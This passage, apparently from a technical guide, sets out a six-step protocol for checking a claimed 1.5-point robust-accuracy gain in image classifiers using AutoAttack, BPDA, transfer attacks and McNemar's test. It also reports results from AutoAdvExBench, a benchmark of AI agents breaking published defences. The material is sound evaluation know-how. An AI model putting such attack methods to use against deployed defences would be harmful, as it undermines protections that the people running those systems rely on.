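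A more ambitious idea is to let a language model write the adapted attack. *AutoAdvExBench*, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether AI agents can break published defences on their own. According to the summary in *Auto-ART*, the best agent broke 75% of the defences that resembled training exercises but only 13% of those in real research code. A stronger language model broke 54% and 21%, respectively. Success on the exercises was therefore a poor predictor of success on real code, which has many files and outdated libraries.

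These rates are probably out of date because AI agents have become much better at programming since early 2025. An agent's failure to break a defence still proves no more than any other failed attack, and breaking a defence outright is a different task from finding the last 150 adversarial examples.

### A protocol for a claim of 1.5 points

Suppose a paper reports 71.0% robust accuracy for a base model and 72.5% after post-processing, on 10,000 images. The steps below start with those that take the least extra work. An image counts against a model once any attack in any step succeeds on it, so further attacks can lower a model's score but not raise it.

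1. **Reproduce the base score.** Run AutoAttack on both models with the same software and the same images. The claim fails if the base model reaches 72.5% or the processed model reaches only 71.0%, because the gain then came from a difference in testing.

2. **Transfer examples from the base.** Attack the base model and keep the image with the highest loss in every case, even where it didn't fool the base. Run the processed model on these images. The claim fails if 150 or more of its surviving images fall, since that removes the whole lead.

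3. **Replace the component's gradient.** Run APGD with BPDA, first using the identity as the substitute and then, if the component changes its input a lot, a trained imitation. For a random component, average over many draws. The claim fails if the processed model's score falls to the base model's or below. Skip this step if the method changed only the weights.

4. **Attack both models with the same budget.** Use the same losses, restarts and number of steps, and double the steps until neither score falls by more than about 0.1 points. The claim fails if the lead disappears. If the processed model's score keeps falling faster than the base model's, the evaluation isn't finished and the lead shouldn't be reported as a gain.

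5. **Count the discordant images.** Take the final result for each image and apply McNemar's test to those that only one model withstood. If a lead of 40 images remains, it is significant only if fewer than about 400 images are discordant. With more, the evidence for any gain is gone. With fewer, there may be a gain of 0.4 points, but the claim of 1.5 has failed.

6. **Repeat with an attack that nobody used in tuning.** Freeze both models first. The new attack should get its information in a different way, for example through a different substitute or from a long query-based search. Another candidate is the Margin Decomposition attack, which according to *Auto-ART* beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. The claim fails if the lead vanishes or is no longer significant.

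The evaluator should run the tests from earlier in this section alongside steps 3 and 4. If the attack fails with unlimited changes or misses planted examples on the processed model but not on the base model, the evaluator should repair the attack before counting any results.

SODEF would have failed at the second step, and the largest MeanSparse model by the third.
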